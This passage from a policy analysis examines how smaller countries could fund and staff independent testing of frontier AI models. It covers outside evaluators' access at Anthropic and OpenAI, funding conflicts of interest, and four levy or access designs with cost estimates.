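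Britain's institute costs more than 15 times as much as a $5 million laboratory. A small country could not copy the institute and would have to concentrate on a few risks.

The British and American institutes got early access without the legal power to demand it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. Companies seem willing to share models with testers who can tell them something useful, which beginners are less able to do.

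Voluntary access also depends on politics. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and moved its focus towards national security and competition with other countries. It kept testing models, but another administration or the companies could end the testing.

The EU has relied on legal powers. Under its AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when a company's documents do not answer the office's questions or when the office suspects a serious risk. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. But it has few technical specialists, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside firms that could help it evaluate models.

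India has money and computing power but has used little of either for testing. Its national AI programme, approved in 2024, set aside Rs 20 crore of about Rs 10,370 crore (0.2 per cent) for safe and trusted AI. The government announced a safety institute in January 2025. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that India was still setting it up a year later. By then the national computing scheme had 38,000 graphics chips and had allocated more than Rs 1,200 crore of computing to over 300 users, mostly to train Indian models. India therefore does not need a mandate that makes foreign companies donate computing time.

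The Global Center on AI Governance set up the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town, according to its *GCG Annual Report* for 2025/2026. Canada's development research agency and Britain's foreign ministry fund the hub through a multi-year grant. The centre also runs certificate courses with three South African universities, and more than 1,000 people registered for its free online course. These courses teach AI governance and ethics, so they may produce good policymakers but are unlikely to produce testers. If a mandate required companies to train people, funding more of these courses would be token compliance.

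### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have recently given outside testers much closer access, and the terms show what a mandate might realistically obtain. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

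METR had built up to this over several reviews. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR could also read non-public material for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could still veto a later review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it did not remove anything.

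With closer access, METR could see how near Anthropic thought AI was to doubling the speed of its research, which a reader of the public report could not have known. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

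METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

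The work took about half a person-year, which a small country could supply by assigning two people for 11 weeks. But METR's staff already knew which data to ask for and what the answers meant, and two newly hired officials would probably have learned much less.

METR's access came with limits on what it could publish. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could state its conclusions freely and disclose that the company had removed evidence, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning and have to trust METR. A country that wanted independent knowledge would only be replacing trust in the company with trust in an American nonprofit, unless its own staff were also there.

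A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its outside assessors, on narrower terms than Anthropic's. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, got six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any requests for further access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, but not its results on the internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings.

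Six Apollo Research evaluators worked inside OpenAI for four months, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators in September.

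Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's published principles for assessors also give it time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay is sensible if the finding would help criminals, but the company could also use it to limit embarrassment.

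A mandate could put local staff into teams like these, if the company approved them and the US government did not object to their nationality. A ministry would need to settle beforehand what these staff could report to it, because an official who knows that a model is dangerous but may not tell the minister is of little use to the country.

Access that a company gives voluntarily can also end. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove that weakness. Even the US trade agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia leave some room for a regulator to inspect software. This is a stronger case for requiring companies to give access than for requiring them to teach.

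### When the tested company pays

Nobody seems to have measured how company money affects the results of AI evaluations, but there is evidence from medicine. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, covered 75 papers on whether the funding of drug and device studies was related to their results. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

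The sponsored studies looked no less rigorous on standard checks of their methods, so the influence may have come from earlier choices, such as which rival treatment to compare the product with, or from later ones about what to publish. Better products might also attract more company money, so the difference may not all be bias. An AI company could similarly get reassuring results from honest testers by steering them towards risks it has already fixed. An institute that accepts company money should at least choose its own questions.

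Audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat offer more direct evidence about who should pay. Each factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Auditors often reported that emissions were just below the legal limit when they were above it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. For about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

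Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited began to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much the pooled payment alone mattered.

A government could copy some of this for AI by collecting a fixed contribution from every large company and paying the testers itself. A country with only one institute cannot assign testers at random, but an experienced foreign institute could recheck its results if the company kept the tested version of the model available. Such rechecks might be more reliable than rechecks of factory smoke.

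The leading AI evaluators mostly refuse payment from the companies they test. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It relies on donations, including about $17 million received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding programme. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, and it will describe its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not own shares in the company they test or depend on it financially.

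Refusing money does not remove every reason to be lenient. An evaluator that loses its access loses much of its influence, so it may hesitate to offend the company. Gyges also points out that METR works in a shared research centre with staff from AI companies and has acknowledged strong social ties to them. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has repeatedly published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which counts in its favour, but the public cannot see what an evaluator leaves out.

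Government money has its own problems. When CAISI published its unflattering results on DeepSeek, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented them as proof of American dominance in AI. The measurements may well be right, but an Indonesian minister choosing between American and Chinese models would have reason to want a second opinion from testers with no AI company of their own country to promote.

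Poorer countries that refuse company money may end up with no testers. Few of them have rich donors who care about AI testing, and their health ministries have more urgent uses for the budget. Foreign aid pays for the African hub, but aid is unreliable. Britain, one of the hub's two funders, announced in 2025 that it would cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. The Global Center on AI Governance already works with Meta and Google. Its work with Google includes a white paper on cloud policy, and Google sells cloud services.

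Company-funded testing is still worth having in that situation. The medical evidence suggests that the bias is moderate and the studies are still useful, and a government that knows about the bias can allow for it. A compulsory contribution may be safer than a voluntary gift because a company that dislikes a report cannot threaten to stop paying, though it could still threaten to leave the country. If five companies paid equal shares, the institute would lose a fifth of its income when one left. If a single company paid for everything, the institute would have to consider its own survival each time it found something wrong.

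## Four designs for an AI mandate compared

Company money is safer for an institute when a law fixes the amount and several companies pay it, but a government could write that law in very different ways. Suppose that foreign AI companies earn $400 million a year in an invented country of 30 million people, and that its government asks for 2 per cent of this, or $8 million. It has four options:

- **Design A:** companies choose their own projects and earn credits, with a multiplier for the spending that the government favours.
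- **Design B:** companies pay into a public fund that runs an independent institute.
- **Design C:** companies owe no money but must give the institute access to their models and host its staff.
- **Design D:** several countries pool B and C.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI revenue | $400 million a year | Invented |
| Obligation | 2 per cent, or $8 million | Invented |
| Companies' profit | 40 per cent of revenue, or $160 million | Invented |
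| Exports to the United States | $10 billion a year | Invented |
| Institute's computing | $2 million a year | Estimate from published test costs |
| One evaluator | $250,000 a year | Estimate from British government pay |

### Design A

The research that Design A adds is:

added research = obligation × share honoured ÷ multiplier × share that companies would not have spent anyway

Suppose companies meet the whole obligation, the multiplier is four and they had already planned half of the spending. The $8 million obligation then requires only $2 million of real spending, of which $1 million is new. Relabelled work counts as spending that would have happened anyway, so it lowers the last term.

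| Case | Share honoured | Multiplier | Share that is new | Added research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100% | 4 | 50% | $1 million |
| Weak enforcement | 59% | 4 | 50% | $0.6 million |
| Credit only above a baseline | 100% | 4 | 100% | $2 million |
| No multiplier | 100% | 1 | 50% | $4 million |

The weak-enforcement case uses the share of due offsets that arms sellers in India had claimed by the end of 2018. Removing the multiplier seems to help most, but its purpose is to steer companies towards training. Without it, they would probably choose the cheapest activity that counts, as the sellers in India did, and might spend the $4 million on data labelling.

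Even in the starting case, $1 million would pay for only four evaluators, and they might all work for the companies. Australia's expectations for data centres have the same weakness, because they let each provider decide what to contribute.

Companies would have little reason to refuse, since $2 million is a small part of $160 million in profit. But if the government made the spending a condition of operating, a treaty like NAFTA could expose it to a claim like the one Canada lost. Damages in that case roughly matched the extra research spending, so the country might have to pay back the $1 million it had gained.

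### Design B

Under Design B, the institute receives the whole $8 million if the companies pay and the government does not cut its own funding in response. The institute has to buy computing before it can hire many people.

One published benchmark gives a rough idea of what testing costs. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can turn advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, cost $125,606 to run once on nine models, or about $14,000 per model. Failed attempts accounted for 62 per cent of the total. Testers can't skip the tasks that models fail, because those tasks show the limits of a model's ability.

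One attempt per task is also too few. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute gave models five attempts at each task in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Five attempts would raise the cost of a test like AutoformBench to about $70,000 a model. They also found that a small computing budget can make a model look weaker than it is. On 12 very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On medical questions, a much larger increase made almost no difference. On hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. So an institute that checks medical advice in the local language would need much less computing than one that tests for hacking ability.

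The $2 million estimate has three parts:

- Testing ten models a year at $100,000 each costs $1 million.
- Two research projects cost about $400,000. The main results of *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a paper on making tests look more like real use, cost about $160,000 in fees, and earlier experiments cost another $32,000.
- Rented chips for work on open-weight models cost $600,000, which is a guess.

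The cost of testing models may not fall over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had dropped dramatically, but that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed the same or risen, probably because people want to test better models that use more computing.

The estimate for staff costs starts from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement for safeguard testers with a September 2026 deadline. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. The middle of its five pay levels averages £110,000, and the employer's pension contribution adds about £18,000. At an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound, salary and pension total about $170,000. An assumed $80,000 more covers payroll taxes, offices, secure equipment and a share of the managers' and lawyers' pay.

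The number of evaluators is then:

(levy − computing) ÷ cost per evaluator = ($8 million − $2 million) ÷ $250,000 = 24

The country may not have 24 people who can do the job at any salary. It could instead hire four experienced foreign supervisors at $400,000 each and 36 local people at $120,000 each (both figures are invented). This mix would suit a new institute better because beginners seem to learn the work mostly from experienced colleagues. Once trained, the local staff might leave for higher pay in London.

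The institute would also lose a third of its staff if companies with a quarter of the revenue withdrew. The levy would fall to $6 million, and with the same computing bill, the institute could afford only 16 evaluators at British pay.

Two schemes resemble Design B. New York will make large frontier developers pay for its oversight office from January 2027. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a voluntary fund into which each leading company might pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that no assessor depended on a company it was testing, and would move them to a different company after a set period.

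The voluntary fund could support existing testers in London or Berkeley without training anyone elsewhere, so a country that wants its own evaluators would need a national institute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government-run assessment could also be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing, because there are only about five frontier companies.

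Few companies would leave a market over a levy of 2 per cent of revenue. A company with a 40 per cent profit margin would still have a margin of 38 per cent, even if every country copied the rule. Because the levy is smaller where revenue is smaller, a small market is much less likely to lose companies over it than over a demand for a $5 million laboratory.

American opposition is a bigger worry than WTO rules. A levy that applies to every large provider is fairly easy to defend under those rules, but the American agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia show that the United States dislikes digital charges that fall mainly on its companies. It also objects to AI rules at home. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that President Trump has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome,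 and that New York's law could be a prime target.

### Design C

Design C raises no money, so the country has to pay its own evaluators. Six of them working inside companies would cost $1.5 million a year at British pay rates. In return, the country would get access to unreleased models, which it cannot buy elsewhere.

The law would have to define that access precisely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed for testing. A company could give generous access to an unreleased model but only two days to test it, or allow a month of testing but share none of its own results.

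Even a clear deadline can defeat the purpose of a mandate. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed American framework that requires a government evaluation before release but lets the developer go ahead if the evaluators do not finish in time. The number of models tested before release then depends on the evaluators' capacity. If an institute has eight evaluators and each model takes four of them a month, it can test two models at once. If three companies release models in the same month, one model is released untested.

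The institute also needs control over the work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied documents from 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. African teams often contributed data, languages and test questions, while outside institutions controlled the computing and the rules. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access had at most partial independence. The sample is small and covers only projects with public documents, but the distinction between contributing to an evaluation and controlling it is useful. An evaluator who translates test questions in a company's office takes part in an evaluation without learning to run one.

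Design C should therefore let the institute choose its own tests, run the models itself, publish unfavourable results and keep its access afterwards. Whether the institute should also be a regulator is harder to settle. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Britain's AI Security Institute should stay out of regulation to protect its reputation as a trusted technical body. The country could keep the roles separate by having a regulator order each inspection and the institute carry it out. The American agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia require such an order for source code inspections.

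Companies would be most likely to refuse Design C, because they would fear leaks of unreleased models, and each country that copied the rule would add more people who could cause one. The American government can also overrule a willing company, as it did with Anthropic in June. That order came less than two weeks after Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its Mythos model, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), an article from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

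Britain had similar trouble in September. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, a delay that would leave only 11 days for evaluation in a four-week testing period. Britain is a close ally with one of the strongest testing teams in the world, so the invented country should expect longer interruptions. Its law could extend the testing period whenever a foreign government delays access, though companies would object to holding back a release because of a dispute between governments.

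### Design D

Suppose two neighbours join the scheme, each with $100 million in foreign AI revenue. At 2 per cent, each would raise $2 million, just enough to pay for the computing and no evaluators. Together, the three countries would raise $12 million. If they tested the same models, they could share one $2 million computing bill and afford 40 evaluators. If they divided the posts in proportion to what each country paid, the invented country would have about 27, three more than it could afford alone, and each neighbour would have six or seven.

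Pooling should also make refusal less likely, because a company would have to protect its unreleased models in one institute instead of three and would lose more revenue by leaving. However, the company could try to split the group by offering one member a data centre if it abandons the levy. The common rules would also have to satisfy every member's trade commitments, so the country with the strictest commitments would limit what the others could demand.

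The main danger for the smaller members of a pooled institute is that the largest one does the important work. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models. A pooled institute could have members take turns leading evaluations and have staff from every member run the models.

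The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has the beginnings of such an arrangement. Its members set up an AI Safety Network in October 2025, and CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists knowledge sharing and research coordination among its functions. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur. The network is voluntary, and the declaration left ministers to work out how to fund it. A levy could provide the money, but the members would have to agree on one, and Malaysia and Indonesia have already negotiated away some of their freedom to impose it.

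### Paying from general taxation

The country could also fund the institute itself. An annual budget of $8 million would cost about 27 cents per person. The table compares this option with the four designs. The ratings are judgements, and the evaluator numbers assume British pay.

| | Added capacity | Independence from companies | Legal risk | Risk of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million of research, perhaps no public evaluators | Low | High as a condition of operating, low in return for a tax break | Low |
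| B | 24 evaluators | Fairly high if the law fixes payments | Moderate | Low from companies, higher from Washington |
| C | Model access, but no money for staff | High only if the law protects publication and continued access | Low to moderate | High |
| D | 40 evaluators in three countries, plus access | As in B and C, though one member may dominate | Set by the strictest member's treaties | Lower than in C |
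| Taxation | 24 evaluators | High | Very low | None, but access remains voluntary |

With public money and companies' cooperation, Britain's institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. But Britain spends about eleven times the invented country's $8 million, and its trouble in September shows that voluntary access is fragile. A tax-funded institute would still benefit from Design C's legal right to test models.

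Taxation also lets a country start small. Four evaluators would cost $1 million, and they could practise cheaply on open-weight models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that one difficult test cost $1,265 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about $9 on the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 at April 2025 prices. The team could learn the basics before the government asked any company for access, which would give companies more reason to take the request seriously.

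The main argument for a levy is that foreign companies pay it, but they may pass some of the cost on to local customers. If they passed on half, the country would save only $4 million a year compared with taxation.

That saving is small next to the possible cost of a trade dispute. Suppose, as in the Indonesian example, that the United States raised its tariff by one percentage point and exporters absorbed half of the increase. They would lose $50 million a year on the country's $10 billion of exports. Taxation would then be the better choice if the levy raised the chance of such a tariff by more than 8 percentage points, or by more than 16 points if the companies absorbed the whole levy.
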